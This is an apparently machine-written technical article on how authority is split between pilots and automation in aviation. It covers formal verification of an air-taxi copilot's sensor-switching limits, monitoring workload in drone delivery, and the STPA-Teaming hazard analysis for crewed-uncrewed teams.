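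nuXmv verified it. The copilot therefore doesn't choose a replacement until a sensor is faulty and the pilot agrees. Bhattacharyya and colleagues say that this captures the intent of the contract without matching it perfectly, and the differences are important.

The formula covers only the first change of sensor. Once the pilot has agreed and a fault is present, the "until" is satisfied, and the formula restricts nothing after that. If a second sensor fails ten minutes later and the pilot disagrees, the copilot could change sensors anyway without violating the formula.

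"Until" is also stricter in this kind of logic than in ordinary English, because it normally requires the second part to happen eventually. A flight in which the pilot rejected every alert would break the formula, even if the copilot had obeyed perfectly. nuXmv found the formula true of every possible run, so the model can't have included such a flight. The check therefore didn't cover a pilot who rejects every alert, which is the case the limit was written for.

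A closer translation of the limit would be:

ALWAYS (pilot disagrees → sensor at the next step = sensor now)

This compares a variable at two different moments, which the team found awkward to express in nuXmv, whose logic refers to future states, while AGREE's refers to past ones. Storing the previous sensor in an extra variable would be one way around this.

The design proof of property 7 is thus stronger than the code check, because it covers every step and every possible answer from the pilot. But it applies only to a copilot that satisfies its contract, and the code check doesn't fully establish that the Soar program does.

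### Fifty queries

The team ran 24 queries in nuXmv for the unreliable sensor and 26 for the aborted landing. The sensor queries took between 6 and 67 execution steps, and the landing queries took between 44 and 140.

Many of these queries had nothing to do with the pilot's authority. Some checked whether the aircraft could reach a certain state, such as an altitude above 10,000. One checked whether the throttle always stayed at or below its maximum of 1.0. Others concerned responses to problems, such as whether a GPS error over the limit always led the copilot to mark a sensor as unreliable. The total measures how widely the team looked for faults, and doesn't mean they proved 50 separate limits on the copilot.

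The checker also needed some facts about the aircraft, so the team supplied a template with the relationship between throttle and altitude, taken from X-Plane, and the thresholds for sensor errors. Without this template, nuXmv produced counterexamples with strange flights. In one, the aircraft stayed on the ground at full throttle. In another, the sensors failed but returned to normal before the copilot could diagnose the fault.

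The first is a flaw in the model, and the template is the right way to fix it. The second could happen to a real aircraft flying between tall buildings, where GPS can fail and recover within seconds. Ruling it out makes the property easier to prove, but the copilot may still have to handle it in flight.

### The errors they found

Designing, simulating and checking the copilot exposed nine errors.

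| Where the error was | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| Copilot's design | The Soar rules did not handle the pilot's "agree" or "disagree" |
| Copilot's design | The rules covered throttle settings below and above 0.9 but not exactly 0.9, and the throttle went past its maximum |
| Copilot's design | The rules missed the pilot's choice after an aborted landing |
| Copilot's design | The copilot did not clear the "abort landing" signal after dealing with it |
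| Copilot's design | The copilot did not check that a sensor was reliable before recommending it |
| Copilot's requirements | Misplaced brackets in the formula for choosing the recommended sensor |
| Expectations of the pilot | The pilot's choice of landing site came one step too late |
| Translation | The translator included a Soar variable that it should have ignored |
| Translation | The translator declared some variables as whole numbers when they could be fractions |

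The missing rule for the pilot's answer most directly affects the limit on the copilot's authority. The pilot's "agree" or "disagree" was handled by separate Java software instead of the copilot's own Soar rules. The aircraft might still have behaved correctly in the simulator, but a proof about the Soar rules would have been of little use because it would not have covered the code that gave the pilot the final decision. The team later put decisions in Soar and calculations in Java, so the nuXmv check covers the copilot's decisions. The Java arithmetic that compares sensors and plans routes still needs its own verification.

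The missing reliability check is more subtle. The AGREE design allowed switching only to a reliable sensor, but the Soar program had no such condition and didn't even have the recommended sensor as a separate item. The team noticed this when they tried to map the design's requirements onto the code.

With three sensors, this error causes trouble only when all three are unreliable. Reliable sensors come at least in pairs, so if the active sensor is unreliable, the other two are either both reliable or both unreliable. If both are reliable, the copilot can't choose badly. If both are unreliable, the design recommends nothing, but the program could replace one bad sensor with another. The pilot, having just approved the change, might reasonably believe that the problem was over. Property 7 would still hold, because the copilot would have obeyed the pilot even though its advice was bad.

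The translator declared the air brake's variable incorrectly, and the checker then reported every property that should have failed as proved. The mistake probably made the model contradictory. For example, if a rule sets the brake to 0.5 but the model allows only whole numbers, the model may have no possible runs, and every property then counts as true because no run can violate it. The team became suspicious because the proofs finished immediately. Engineers can guard against this error by including a few properties they know are false and confirming that the checker rejects them.

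### Delays between the copilot and the aircraft

A command from Soar took time to have an effect in the Java software. Until then, the copilot still had the old information, so the same rule applied again and it repeated the command. The team fixed this by storing a copy of each command and blocking repeats until the first had taken effect.

Sending the same throttle setting twice does no harm, but repeating a command that changes a setting relative to its current value can, as the 737 MAX's repeated trim movements showed. The fix is to have the copilot wait for its first command to take effect, but it may then wait indefinitely if that command is lost.

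nuXmv works on models whose parts all change together, one step at a time. A delay appears in such a model only if somebody puts it there, which makes timing faults of this kind easy to miss in a proof. Simulation is better at exposing them, and so is testing on the computers that will actually fly.

### Keeping the design and the code together

Several of these difficulties arose because one group wrote the Soar program while another wrote the AGREE model. Bhattacharyya and colleagues would prefer to build the program from the interface and requirements in the model, and to update both together. Neogi and colleagues also see advantages in a shared model. It kept the project's requirements and assumptions in one place, so specialists could detect conflicts early and see what a change in the pilot's role would affect.

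However, Neogi and colleagues warn in the slides for their paper against treating one model as the single source of truth, because a mistake in it can spread to everything built from it. The project's own errors support both views. Generating the code from the model would have prevented the missing reliability check, but it would also have copied the misplaced brackets into the copilot. A sensible compromise is to generate the routine parts and have separate people write the tests.

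### When the pilot doesn't answer

The design's most important assumption was that the pilot replies. In 2021 the team left the cases of a silent or slow pilot for later work. They then studied those cases with AMASE, a tool that adds faults to an AGREE model and checks which properties still hold. In *A Framework for Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, Davis, who led the project at Collins Aerospace, gives a delayed pilot response as an example of the faults they studied.

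In *Design and Validation of Learning Aware HMI For Learning-Enabled Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, Ganeriwala, Jones and colleagues (2025) modelled a pilot who never answers. Two requirements failed. One was that the pilot responds, which fails by definition. The other was property 8, for which AMASE produced a two-step counterexample.

| | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Active sensor | Sensor 1 | Sensor 1 |
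| Is it reliable? | No | No |
| Pilot's answer | None | None |
| Was a reliable sensor available one step earlier? | (no earlier step) | Yes |

At the second step, none of the three exceptions in property 8 applies, because sensor 1 has been unreliable for more than a moment, a better sensor was available, and the pilot hasn't disagreed. The copilot has stayed within its limit, but the aircraft is navigating by a sensor that the copilot has judged to be wrong.

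The designers could accept this or give the copilot more authority, and in the later version they gave it more. If the pilot doesn't respond within five seconds and the error is in the most serious range, the copilot switches to a reliable sensor by itself.

This limit differs from the original one. A pilot can still prevent the change by saying "disagree", but silence, which used to block the change, now allows it. The pilot has moved from giving consent to holding a veto, much as a Patriot operator does when the battery switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode. Ganeriwala and colleagues still describe the pilot as having ultimate authority over final decisions, but that is true only if the pilot answers within five seconds.

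The change is probably right for a serious error. At 60 knots an aircraft covers about 150 metres in five seconds, and a pilot busy landing may have no attention to spare for a question about sensors. But a pilot may also be silent while comparing the three positions on the display. Designers need to decide whether a "disagree" after six seconds should reverse the change, and they need evidence to support the choice of five seconds, just as Boeing needed evidence for its four.

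Ganeriwala and colleagues demonstrated the automatic change in X-Plane. Their AMASE counterexample comes from a model in which the bad sensor stays active if the pilot does not respond, so it is evidence that the new rule is needed but does not prove that the rule is safe.

### Teaching the copilot when to speak

A copilot that reports every small discrepancy will annoy the pilot, so this one also learns which alerts a pilot wants. It sorts sensor errors into four ranges. In the normal range it never alerts the pilot, and in the most serious range it always does. In the two ranges between, called level 1 and level 2, it learns from the pilot's reactions whether to alert, separately for each sensor.

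The copilot learns by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its choices according to rewards. Each trial introduced a random sensor error, and the copilot decided whether to give an alert. A script with fixed answers stood in for the pilot. The copilot received +1 if its decision matched the script's answer and −1 if it didn't.

Neogi and colleagues report that the researchers had no principled way to decide when to stop the training. They ran 50 trials and tracked the score for each choice. After about 35 trials, the score for giving an alert settled near 1.70 and the score for staying quiet near −1.60.

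These scores are not probabilities. Under one of the selection methods the team tried, the Boltzmann method, the chance of giving an alert depends on the difference between the scores and on a setting called temperature, T:

chance of alert = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1.70 + 1.60) / T))

If the two rules compete in the same situation, the copilot gives the alert about 96% of the time when the temperature T is 1 and about 75% of the time when T is 3. A high temperature is useful early in training because the copilot tries both choices. In flight, it would sometimes make the copilot give the wrong answer even after it had learned the right one.

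The result also depended on the scores the copilot started with, and a different rule for stopping could produce a different final threshold. Neogi and colleagues call the decision to stop "more an art than a science". Two copies of the copilot could therefore learn from the same pilot but give alerts at different points, which is awkward for certification because every aircraft of a type is expected to behave the same way.

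Some of the results published in 2025 are also hard to reconcile. According to the table of preferences, the pilot wanted no level 1 alerts from the inertial unit, yet the copilot's score for alerting at low error was strongly positive, at 0.95. For the lidar, the pilot wanted level 1 alerts, but the score was −1.00. The experiment's description gives a third version, in which the scripted pilot wants alerts from level 2 upwards. The trials show that the copilot's behaviour changes with feedback, but they are weak evidence that it learned what this pilot wanted.

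The copilot also gave fewer false alarms when it learned separate preferences for different kinds of error and phases of flight. If it learned a single preference, a pilot who dismissed minor GPS alerts while cruising could cause it to suppress alerts during a landing, when the same error is more dangerous. Because a pilot can't accept or reject an alert that never appears, this would reduce the pilot's authority even if the rules about who decides stayed the same.

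### What "proved" means for a copilot that learns

Davis reports that the team proved each requirement again for the learning version. This is possible because the contracts restrict what the copilot may learn without describing how it learns. They require it to treat a sensor with a normal error as reliable and one with a very serious error as unreliable, whatever has happened in training. For the error ranges in between, the contracts cover the exchange of alerts and answers. Ganeriwala and colleagues say their design model doesn't represent how an answer changes the likelihood of a later alert.

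The arrangement resembles runtime assurance, where a simple, trusted part limits a complicated one. It is a good way to use a learning component, because poor training can then cause irritating or missing alerts at levels 1 and 2 but can't silence the most serious ones. The proof does not show that the copilot has learned the right preferences, or that a pilot's preferences are safe.

Checking the learning itself remains difficult. In *Enabling Formal Verification in a Common Model of Cognition* (2026), Ganeriwala, Matsumuro and colleagues hand-translated three small models, each written in both Soar and ACT-R (a system for simulating human thought), into nuXmv's language. One model simulates eating when hungry and drinking when thirsty, another recalls facts, and the third measures water with two jugs. The researchers found the translation tedious and error-prone, and did not run an automated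 check. They left out learning and ACT-R's random variation in memory.

They plan to build a compiler to do the translation while extending the method to cover learning and response times. So far, they have tested the method only on toy problems. If the plan succeeds, analysts might be able to replace the one-line contract for the pilot with a model of somebody who forgets, hesitates or is busy.

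### What still needs pilots in a simulator

The project's claims rest on several kinds of evidence.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| In the design, a pilot's "disagree" leaves the sensor unchanged | Proved, whether or not the pilot keeps the contract |
| In the code, the copilot chooses no new sensor before the pilot first agrees | Verified for the translated Soar rules, with the AW609 template |
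| A bad sensor doesn't stay in use without a reason | Proved if the pilot always answers, and shown to be false if the pilot is silent |
| The copilot changes sensors after five seconds of silence | Demonstrated in simulation |
| The copilot adapts to a pilot's preferences | Trained and tested with scripted answers |
| Pilots notice the alert, answer in time and answer correctly | Not established. Needs trials with pilots |

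An air taxi's passengers would depend most on the last claim. Pilots have little experience with cockpit software that prompts them to settle a disagreement between sensors, so designers would have to test their reactions in a simulator.

A useful trial would have to include wrong alerts as well as right ones, because otherwise a pilot who always presses "agree" would get a perfect score. It should also introduce the fault when the pilot is busy, for instance during an aborted landing. To show with 95% confidence that pilots leave fewer than one alert in 100 unanswered, researchers would need about 300 independent alerts, all answered. Fifty answers from one script are too few, and 300 from one pilot wouldn't be independent, because the pilot would soon learn to expect the alerts.

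## Drone delivery: who must watch when authority and responsibility are split

The air-taxi copilot alerted its pilot when a decision was due, but a pilot who supervises delivery drones from the ground may get no such alert. Software plans the route, releases the drone and flies it, but the pilot is responsible for the result. Even if no procedure requires the pilot to watch each step, a pilot who doesn't watch can't prevent an accident.

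### Work that appears on no task list

An authority-responsibility mismatch exists when one agent has the authority to carry out a task but another is responsible for its outcome. Ijtsma, Pritchett and Bhattacharyya (2015), in *Computational Simulation of Authority-Responsibility Mismatches in Air-Ground Function Allocation*, trace the idea to a 1985 paper by Woods. The responsible agent has to find out how the task is going, monitor whoever is doing it and perhaps step in. A list of who does what omits this work because it records only authority.

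Suppose dispatch software takes over the pilot's job of releasing each drone for take-off. The pilot now has to check that the software was right to release the drone, and needs battery data from the software to do so, even though the formal division of work shows the pilot with one task fewer.

US rules make such mismatches hard to avoid. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* (2026) reports a talk by Pritchett, the head of aerospace engineering at Penn State University. She explained that under FAA rule 91.3, even a remote pilot can't delegate responsibility for a safe flight, so every safety task the pilot hands to software creates a mismatch.

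The same thing can happen with a pilot on board. Researchers found that some electric air taxis were hard to control while changing from winged to vertical flight, and proposed an automatic hover mode. Neogi and colleagues point out that the mode could engage below a certain speed or control how quickly the aircraft slows down. Some versions would make the aircraft's behavior harder for pilots to follow, so they would have to check the displays often.

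### How a simulator finds the hidden work

Work Models that Compute (WMC) is open-source simulation software that can estimate this extra work before anyone builds the system. Its basic unit is the action, a piece of work that one agent can do at one time. An action reads some information, changes other information and has a rule for when it is next due. Designers describe actions separately from agents, so they can move an action from a person to software without rewriting it.

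Designers also assign each action twice, once for authority and once for responsibility. When the action comes due, the simulator compares the two assignments:

if authority ≠ responsibility, give the responsible agent a monitoring action

The table shows how this might work for the release of a drone.

| Part of the model | Example |
|---|---|
| Action | Release the drone for take-off |
| Information it needs | Battery condition and length of the flight |
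| Information it changes | The drone's status, from "waiting" to "departed" |
| When it is due | When loading is complete |
| Authority | Dispatch software |
| Responsibility | Remote pilot |
| What the simulator adds | The remote pilot monitors the release |

The simulator logs the time of every action and each time one agent needs information that another produced. Designers can then see when a pilot's work piles up and how much data has to move between agents. *Modeling the monitoring inherent within aviation function allocations* (Pritchett and Bhattacharyya, 2016) explains that designers can compare many arrangements because the simulator detects the need for monitoring automatically.

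Ijtsma and colleagues tried 25 arrangements for three airliners approaching Schiphol airport in Amsterdam. They sorted the work into eight groups, such as controlling speed and managing the descent, and assigned each group to either the flight crews or the air traffic controller. They divided authority in five ways and responsibility in the same five ways, so the two divisions matched in only five of the 25 combinations. The other 20 required monitoring.

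The total demand on an agent depended more on its responsibilities than on its authority. A controller who is responsible for everything has to perform or monitor every action, so after handing an action to a flight crew, the controller still has to monitor it. Dividing authority about equally also meant that the crews and the controller needed a lot of information from each other, because each was doing part of the same job.

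These totals are counts of actions. They don't show whether watching a task is easier or harder than doing it, because the monitoring actions in the study were empty placeholders.

### The cookie-delivery study

*Computational Modeling of Monitoring within Human-Autonomy Teams with Distributed Information* (Villa and Pritchett, 2022) applied this kind of modelling to teams whose members have different information. Neogi and colleagues describe a Penn State study, led by Pritchett, of a business that delivers cookies by drone. The remote operator can't see the aircraft during a delivery.

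The researchers simulated a day in which five electric vehicles flew 30 missions, or 60 flights in all. They gave one vehicle a degraded battery. If nobody detected the fault, the vehicle would eventually take off without enough energy to complete its flight.

Neogi and colleagues compared basic, full and extended forms of monitoring. They don't define the three forms, but the names suggest increasingly thorough checks. For example, a simple check of a battery might read its charge, while a more thorough one might also compare its recent performance with the energy needed for the next flight.

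None of the forms of monitoring detected the bad battery every time without ever raising a false alarm. The slides by Neogi and colleagues plot the probability of detecting the problem against the probability of a false alarm. They cover monitoring of flight dynamics, maintenance and requests for flight authorisation, with the work divided among the team in different ways. The paper doesn't state the rates, so readers can't tell from it whether the best monitor was good enough for a real delivery service.

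A monitor's detection rate and false-alarm rate both matter because most batteries are healthy. In a hypothetical example, a monitor detects 90% of unsafe departures and wrongly stops 5% of safe ones. In a day with 60 planned flights, one of them unsafe, it would raise about three false alarms and have a 10% chance of missing the unsafe flight. A stricter threshold would catch more unsafe flights but also stop more safe ones.

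The accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct alarm. Suppose a battery should have 80% of its energy left after a delivery but has only 70%, and the next flight needs 40%. An alarm would be correct if the monitor is meant to detect batteries that differ from the ideal, but false if it is meant to stop flights that can't finish.

According to the slides, monitoring across a team cannot be perfect, because the agents have different knowledge and information and the monitoring happens at a different time from the work. A technician who checks the battery after a landing may not know how far the drone will fly next. The pilot knows the route but may not see the battery data until just before take-off.

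The monitoring also added to the agents' workload and the data they had to exchange. More thorough checking can therefore be counterproductive if it delays another check.

### Three battery tests in 90 seconds

Suppose three drones finish loading at the same time. The software will launch all three 90 seconds later unless the pilot stops it. The pilot tests each battery by running it under load on the launch pad. Each test takes 40 seconds and can't be done after take-off.

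| Drone | Test starts | Test would end | Launch | Can the test prevent a bad launch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 s | 40 s | 90 s | Yes, with 50 seconds to spare |
| B | 40 s | 80 s | 90 s | Yes, with 10 seconds to spare |
| C | 80 s | 120 s | 90 s | No. The drone leaves 10 seconds into the test |

If drone C has the degraded battery, the pilot's careful work on A and B doesn't help. The pilot also doesn't look overworked. If the drones leave in groups of three every 20 minutes, the tests take two minutes in every 20, or 10% of the pilot's time. Average workload wouldn't show the problem, so the simulator has to record when each action is due.

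The problem is worse if the pilot is already busy. If a customer's call takes up the first 60 seconds, the test of drone A can't finish until the 100-second mark, and all three drones leave without a completed test.

The pilot may not realise that the missed tests matter. Neogi and colleagues observe that delaying ordinary work has immediate consequences, whereas missed monitoring usually goes unnoticed if everything is going well. In a ten-hour day, this pilot would miss 30 tests of drone C. If one flight in 1,000 has a bad battery, the pilot would skip tests without harm for about 33 days, on average, before a missed test made any difference.

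### Making sure the check happens

Busy airline crews have had the same problem, and crew resource management now explicitly requires monitoring that pilots might otherwise postpone or skip. Neogi and colleagues suggest that new kinds of operation may need an equivalent. The delivery company could put each battery test on the pilot's task list and stop the software from launching a drone until the pilot has recorded the result. A late test would then delay the delivery instead of letting an unsafe drone take off.

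This changes the pilot's veto into a consent requirement. A pilot who is behind schedule may tick the box without doing the test, but asking for the measured voltage would make that harder. A required test also gives the pilot something to do, which should help if, as the Fitts report held, people are poor at passive monitoring in particular.

The company could also launch drone C 30 seconds later, which would give the pilot time to test all three, provided nothing else came up.

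The pilot also needs to see how much energy is available and how much the flight requires. A battery's display usually shows charge as a percentage of what the battery can hold now, so a battery that has lost 40% of its capacity may read 100% but hold only 60% of the energy it held when new. If a flight needs 70% of a new battery's energy, the display would make it look safe, but the battery would run out in the air. If the pilot and the software rely on the same faulty estimate, the pilot will repeat the software's mistake, much as the Patriot crew did in its identification check.

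Some tasks have to happen at a particular moment, so people and software must be able to interrupt less urgent work. The pilot on the phone, for example, could have an alert when a test is due and a button that puts the customer on hold.

Companies with several pilots also have to plan handoffs. If one pilot tests drones A and B and then goes off shift, the replacement might assume that C has passed too. Neogi and colleagues want team members to have synchronised access to the same data and to communicate in a way that fits their other work. For example, a pilot who is listening to the radio may find a text message easier to handle than a call. The company could schedule handoffs between launches and have the outgoing pilot list every unfinished test. It could also use a hazard analysis to look for other ways a handoff might go wrong.

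Software could do some of the monitoring. Pritchett criticised most automation for being unable to detect its own limits and request help. Brinkmann, a reporter for Aerospace America, quotes Pritchett as wanting automation to run regular system checks and report when something is going wrong. If the drones tested their own batteries, all three tests could run at once and the pilot would only have to deal with failures.

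The pilot would still be responsible for those tests, so the mismatch would move to the testing software. That is probably worthwhile if the software is simple and its failures are obvious. A drone that can't launch without a test result is much easier to supervise than one that launches unless it detects a fault.

### One pilot and many aircraft

FAA rule 107.35 prohibits one person from operating several drones at once, though operators can request a waiver. ASSURE (2021), a drone safety research alliance, describes the rule as a limit on commercial and public-safety flights. In May 2025, Neogi and colleagues reported that small-drone operators were already getting approval for a few people to run many aircraft. The FAA was reviewing each case separately because the regulations did not set out requirements for such operations. Neogi and colleagues expect approvals for riskier operations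 to come in stages, as regulators gain confidence in the technology.

A maximum number of drones per pilot would be easy to verify but crude. With 40-second battery tests, the pilot in the example can't keep up with three drones that launch together, but could test 20 drones that leave one minute apart, with 20 seconds free after each test.

Evidence from delivery operations also suggests that the number of aircraft is a poor guide to a pilot's workload. *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues, 2025) modelled a pilot supervising a large fleet of highly autonomous delivery drones over a city. The number of drones had only a small effect on workload, and the visual and mental demands of particular tasks seemed to explain more of the changes. Some earlier studies found that people struggled with three or more vehicles, but a drone that needs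 frequent instructions takes far more of a pilot's attention than one that flies its own route.

Good spacing doesn't help when one event affects the whole fleet. If a sudden storm requires the pilot to make a 40-second decision about each of 20 drones, the last drone will wait more than 13 minutes. Each drone therefore needs a safe response that doesn't depend on the pilot, such as landing at a nearby site. Anyone reviewing a waiver should ask what happens in the worst few minutes, since reviewers can learn little about them from routine operations.

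Neogi and colleagues warn that a pilot with too little to do may respond slowly, so a company can't make supervision safe just by automating more of it.

### What simulated agents can show about people

Ijtsma and colleagues used perfect agents in the Schiphol study, which acted immediately, made no mistakes and monitored every action as it happened. This meant that any problem would come from how the work was divided, not from a slow or careless person. If a perfect agent has to do five things in a second, better training won't make the job possible for a human.

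As with model checking, finding no problem is weaker evidence than finding one, because a perfect agent doesn't get bored, misread a display or stop testing batteries after a month without a failure. Lee and Bass made the agents in *Simulating Task Sharing with Delegation for Autonomy and Authority* somewhat more realistic by limiting how many tasks each could do at once. Their simulation of air traffic work counted both on-time and delayed tasks, so it could reveal a late check like the one on drone C. But someone still has to choose the capacity limit, and a real person's limit varies with fatigue and the tasks involved.

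Simulated agents can also perform worse than people. An experienced pilot might anticipate the triple launch and test one battery early, or remember that drone C had seemed slow that morning. If the model doesn't include such behavior, the simulation will show a late test that a real pilot would have avoided. Barrett and IJtsma's *Modeling Contingency Management in Unmanned Aircraft Systems Traffic Management* combines simulation with cognitive walkthroughs, in which analysts go through a scenario step by step and ask what each person would know and do. Walkthroughs are a sensible way to find missing actions, although people don't always behave as they or the analysts expect.

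Trials with people are still needed, and they have begun cautiously. In NASA's MPATH project, researchers flew five drones at once at the Langley research centre, but each supervisor monitored only one. According to Aerospace America, they then used simulations to study supervisors who monitored several aircraft. Such trials can measure how quickly people notice a bad battery when three tests are due at once. But an afternoon in a simulator can't reproduce a month of missing tests without harm, so researchers would also need records from working delivery services to find out how often pilots skip tests.

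## Crewed and uncrewed aircraft flying together: searching for unsafe combinations of commands

A pilot who leads an uncrewed aircraft on a mission may steer it, let its software fly it, or take back control. The delivery-drone pilot mostly had to watch the software, but here the pilot and the software both give commands, and two commands that are safe separately can be dangerous together. Andrew Kopeikin, Nancy Leveson and colleagues at MIT developed STPA-Teaming, a method that searches for such combinations before anyone builds the aircraft. It extends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a form of hazard analysis that treats safety as a control problem.

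### How STPA works

An accident can happen even when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a Tupolev that landed in Moscow in 2012. Its reverse thrust would deploy only if switches detected weight on the wheels, and they did not detect it after a soft touchdown in a crosswind. The pilots expected reverse thrust and raised the engine power to stop sooner, which drove the aircraft forwards until it hit a highway embankment.

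A functional hazard assessment, such as Boeing's for the 737 MAX, lists the ways a function can go wrong. STPA starts with the harm and works back to the commands that could cause it.

The analysts begin by listing losses, meaning anything the people involved would find unacceptable to lose, such as lives, an aircraft or the mission. They then list hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss in the worst-case environment, such as two aircraft flying closer together than the minimum separation. A mountain isn't a hazard in this sense, because designers can't control where it is, but flying too close to one is. The analysts then restate each hazard as a constraint that prevents it, such as a requirement that aircraft keep the minimum separation.

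Next, the analysts draw a diagram called a control structure. It shows every controller, human or machine, with arrows for the commands it gives and the feedback it receives. Each controller also has a model of whatever it controls, such as a software estimate of the aircraft's position or a pilot's mental model.

The analysts then take each command in the diagram and ask when it would be unsafe to give it, to withhold it, to give it too early or too late, or to apply it for too long or too short a time. Finally, they look for scenarios that would explain each unsafe command, and for scenarios in which a controller gives a safe command but the aircraft doesn't carry it out.

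*Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives an example in which an operator approves plans that software proposes for a fleet of drones. One unsafe command is an approval given when the plan no longer achieves the mission's aims. This could happen if the software revises the plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new version. Limiting how often the software may revise a plan under review would help more than telling the operator to work faster.

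### Two sensible requirements and a collision

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft is flying at 5,000 feet towards a ridge that it can safely cross at 6,000. A crewed aircraft is directly above it at 7,000. The pilot and the uncrewed aircraft's software can each order the uncrewed aircraft to climb 1,000 feet.

An analyst who examines only the pilot finds that failing to order a climb before the ridge is unsafe, and so requires the pilot to order one. An analyst who examines only the software writes the same requirement for the software. If both controllers order a climb, the uncrewed aircraft climbs 2,000 feet and reaches the crewed aircraft's altitude.

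The danger is visible once the analyst lists what the two controllers might do together.

| Pilot | Software | Uncrewed aircraft's altitude | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders no climb | Orders no climb | 5,000 ft | May hit the ridge |
| Orders a climb | Orders no climb | 6,000 ft | Safe |
| Orders no climb | Orders a climb | 6,000 ft | Safe |
| Orders a climb | Orders a climb | 7,000 ft | May hit the crewed aircraft |

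Whether the pilot's order is safe depends entirely on the software's order. A careful analyst could find this with ordinary STPA by describing the software's order as part of the situation, but Kopeikin and colleagues argue that the basic method gives too little guidance for doing so systematically.

Cars have had the same problem. *Application of STPA to the integration of multiple control systems* (2014), an MIT thesis, describes a way to compare unsafe commands across controllers. Applying the method to three driver-assistance systems meant for the same car revealed conflicts that would have prevented the systems from working together on the road.

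### Nine dynamics of collaborative control

To know where to look for such conflicts, Kopeikin and colleagues identified nine dynamics, or patterns of interaction, that occur when several controllers work together.

| Dynamic | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers keep their pictures of the situation consistent | Pilot and software have the same position for the ridge |
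| Lateral coordination | Controllers fit their actions together without one commanding the other | Two uncrewed aircraft settle which passes first |
| Mutually closing control loops | Each controller supplies part of the control of one process | One aircraft tracks a fire while another drops water on it |
| Shared authority | More than one controller may give the same command | Pilot and software can both order a climb |
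| Transfer of authority | One controller passes a command to another | The pilot hands steering to a ground station |
| Dynamic authority | What a controller may do changes during the mission | The uncrewed aircraft chooses its route except near the crewed one |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who commands whom changes | Another aircraft takes over as leader |
| Dynamic membership | Controllers or aircraft join and leave | A third aircraft arrives halfway through |
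| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers come and go | A hill blocks the radio |

Shared authority can protect against one controller's failure. For example, the F-16's pilot and its ground collision avoidance system can both pull the aircraft out of a dive. But as the ridge example shows, when authority is shared, both controllers can also act, or each can leave the job to the other.

A transfer of control takes time, so there may be a period when neither controller is in charge, or both are. An automated car's handover to its driver is an example of such a transfer.

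With dynamic authority, the rules depend on the situation. For example, the later air-taxi copilot could act alone on a serious sensor error after five seconds of silence from the pilot. If the pilot's clock and the copilot's differed by a second, the two could disagree about who was allowed to decide.

Kopeikin and colleagues also classify the structure of a team in seven ways: the types of controllers, their hierarchy, their intentions, how they are connected, what information they exchange, how their roles are set, and whether their designers developed them together. Joint development matters because aircraft from different makers may not operate together until they are in service. Their software might exchange messages without error but use different rules for which aircraft gives way.

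### Order, timing and the handover

According to Kopeikin's MIT thesis, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (2024), analysts use STPA-Teaming to look for four kinds of authority problems: gaps, overlaps, transfers and mismatches. In the ridge example, a gap means nobody has the authority to order the climb, and an overlap means both controllers have it. A transfer can create either problem for a few seconds. A mismatch could leave the software in control of altitude while the pilot is responsible for avoiding the ridge, similar to what happened with the delivery drones.

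The four combinations in the ridge example don't account for timing, so the method also compares when each command or period of control starts and ends. Suppose the software is handing the pilot control of the uncrewed aircraft's altitude. The aircraft climbs at 2,000 feet a minute, so it needs 30 seconds to gain 1,000 feet.

| Order of events | Result |
|---|---|
| Software gives up control 40 seconds before the ridge, and the pilot takes it at 25 seconds | Even if the pilot orders a climb at once, the aircraft arrives 167 feet too low |
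| Pilot takes control at 45 seconds, and the software gives it up at 35 | For ten seconds both can order a climb, which could take the aircraft to 7,000 feet |
| Software orders a climb and immediately hands over, but the pilot's display is three seconds behind | The pilot sees level flight and orders another climb, also to 7,000 feet |

The delayed display is the hardest of these to foresee because both controllers order a climb even though exactly one is in charge at every moment, so a rule against overlapping authority would not prevent it.

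The analyst then looks for causes. Kopeikin and colleagues start with each controller's own decisions, then examine the collaboration between controllers, and finally consider other factors. The software might order the climb earlier than the pilot expects. The pilot's understanding of the flight might be out of date. The radio might lose the acknowledgement of a climb order, so that the pilot sends it again.

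From these cases the analyst can derive a requirement for the handover:

- The software keeps control of altitude until it receives the pilot's acknowledgement, and from then on the aircraft accepts altitude commands only from the pilot.
- The handover message states the altitude the aircraft is heading for, including any climb already ordered.
- The software does not hand over in the last ten seconds before a climb is due.
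- If the radio link fails after the handover, the software takes control back.

The ten seconds would need evidence from trials with pilots. Designers could also change the command from "climb 1,000 feet" to "climb to 6,000 feet". Ordering the climb twice would then do no harm, whoever was in charge, but the change wouldn't help if nobody ordered the climb.

### Keeping the list short enough to read

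The number of combinations grows quickly. If each of *c* controllers can give or withhold each of *k* commands, there are 2^(*c* × *k*) combinations. Two controllers and two commands give 16 combinations, which a person could review. A pilot and four uncrewed aircraft with three commands give 2¹⁵, or 32,768, without counting differences in timing.

Kopeikin wrote an algorithm that limits this growth by leaving out detail at first (abstraction) and automates part of the search. For example, an analyst could consider only whether each command comes from no controller, one controller or more than one. Three commands then produce 3³, or 27, cases. The analyst can discard the harmless or impossible cases and restore the detail in the rest.

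This works only if the missing detail doesn't matter. "Exactly one controller orders a climb" doesn't specify which aircraft receives the order. If it goes to an aircraft that isn't approaching the ridge, the aircraft that is approaching will still hit it. Neogi and colleagues say that refining the cases according to the nine dynamics exposes unsafe combinations that abstraction would have hidden.

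### What the analyses found

Neogi and colleagues report that researchers have used STPA-Teaming on several missions in which a pilot and an uncrewed aircraft shared tasks, and that it can reveal causes analysts had not systematically considered before. Kopeikin used it in a case study of a crewed-uncrewed team and found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed.

The comparison is encouraging, but the method's own developer made it. An analyst who reviews a system a second time would probably find something new with any method. A stronger test would give separate teams the same unfamiliar design and equal time, with some teams using ordinary STPA and others using STPA-Teaming.

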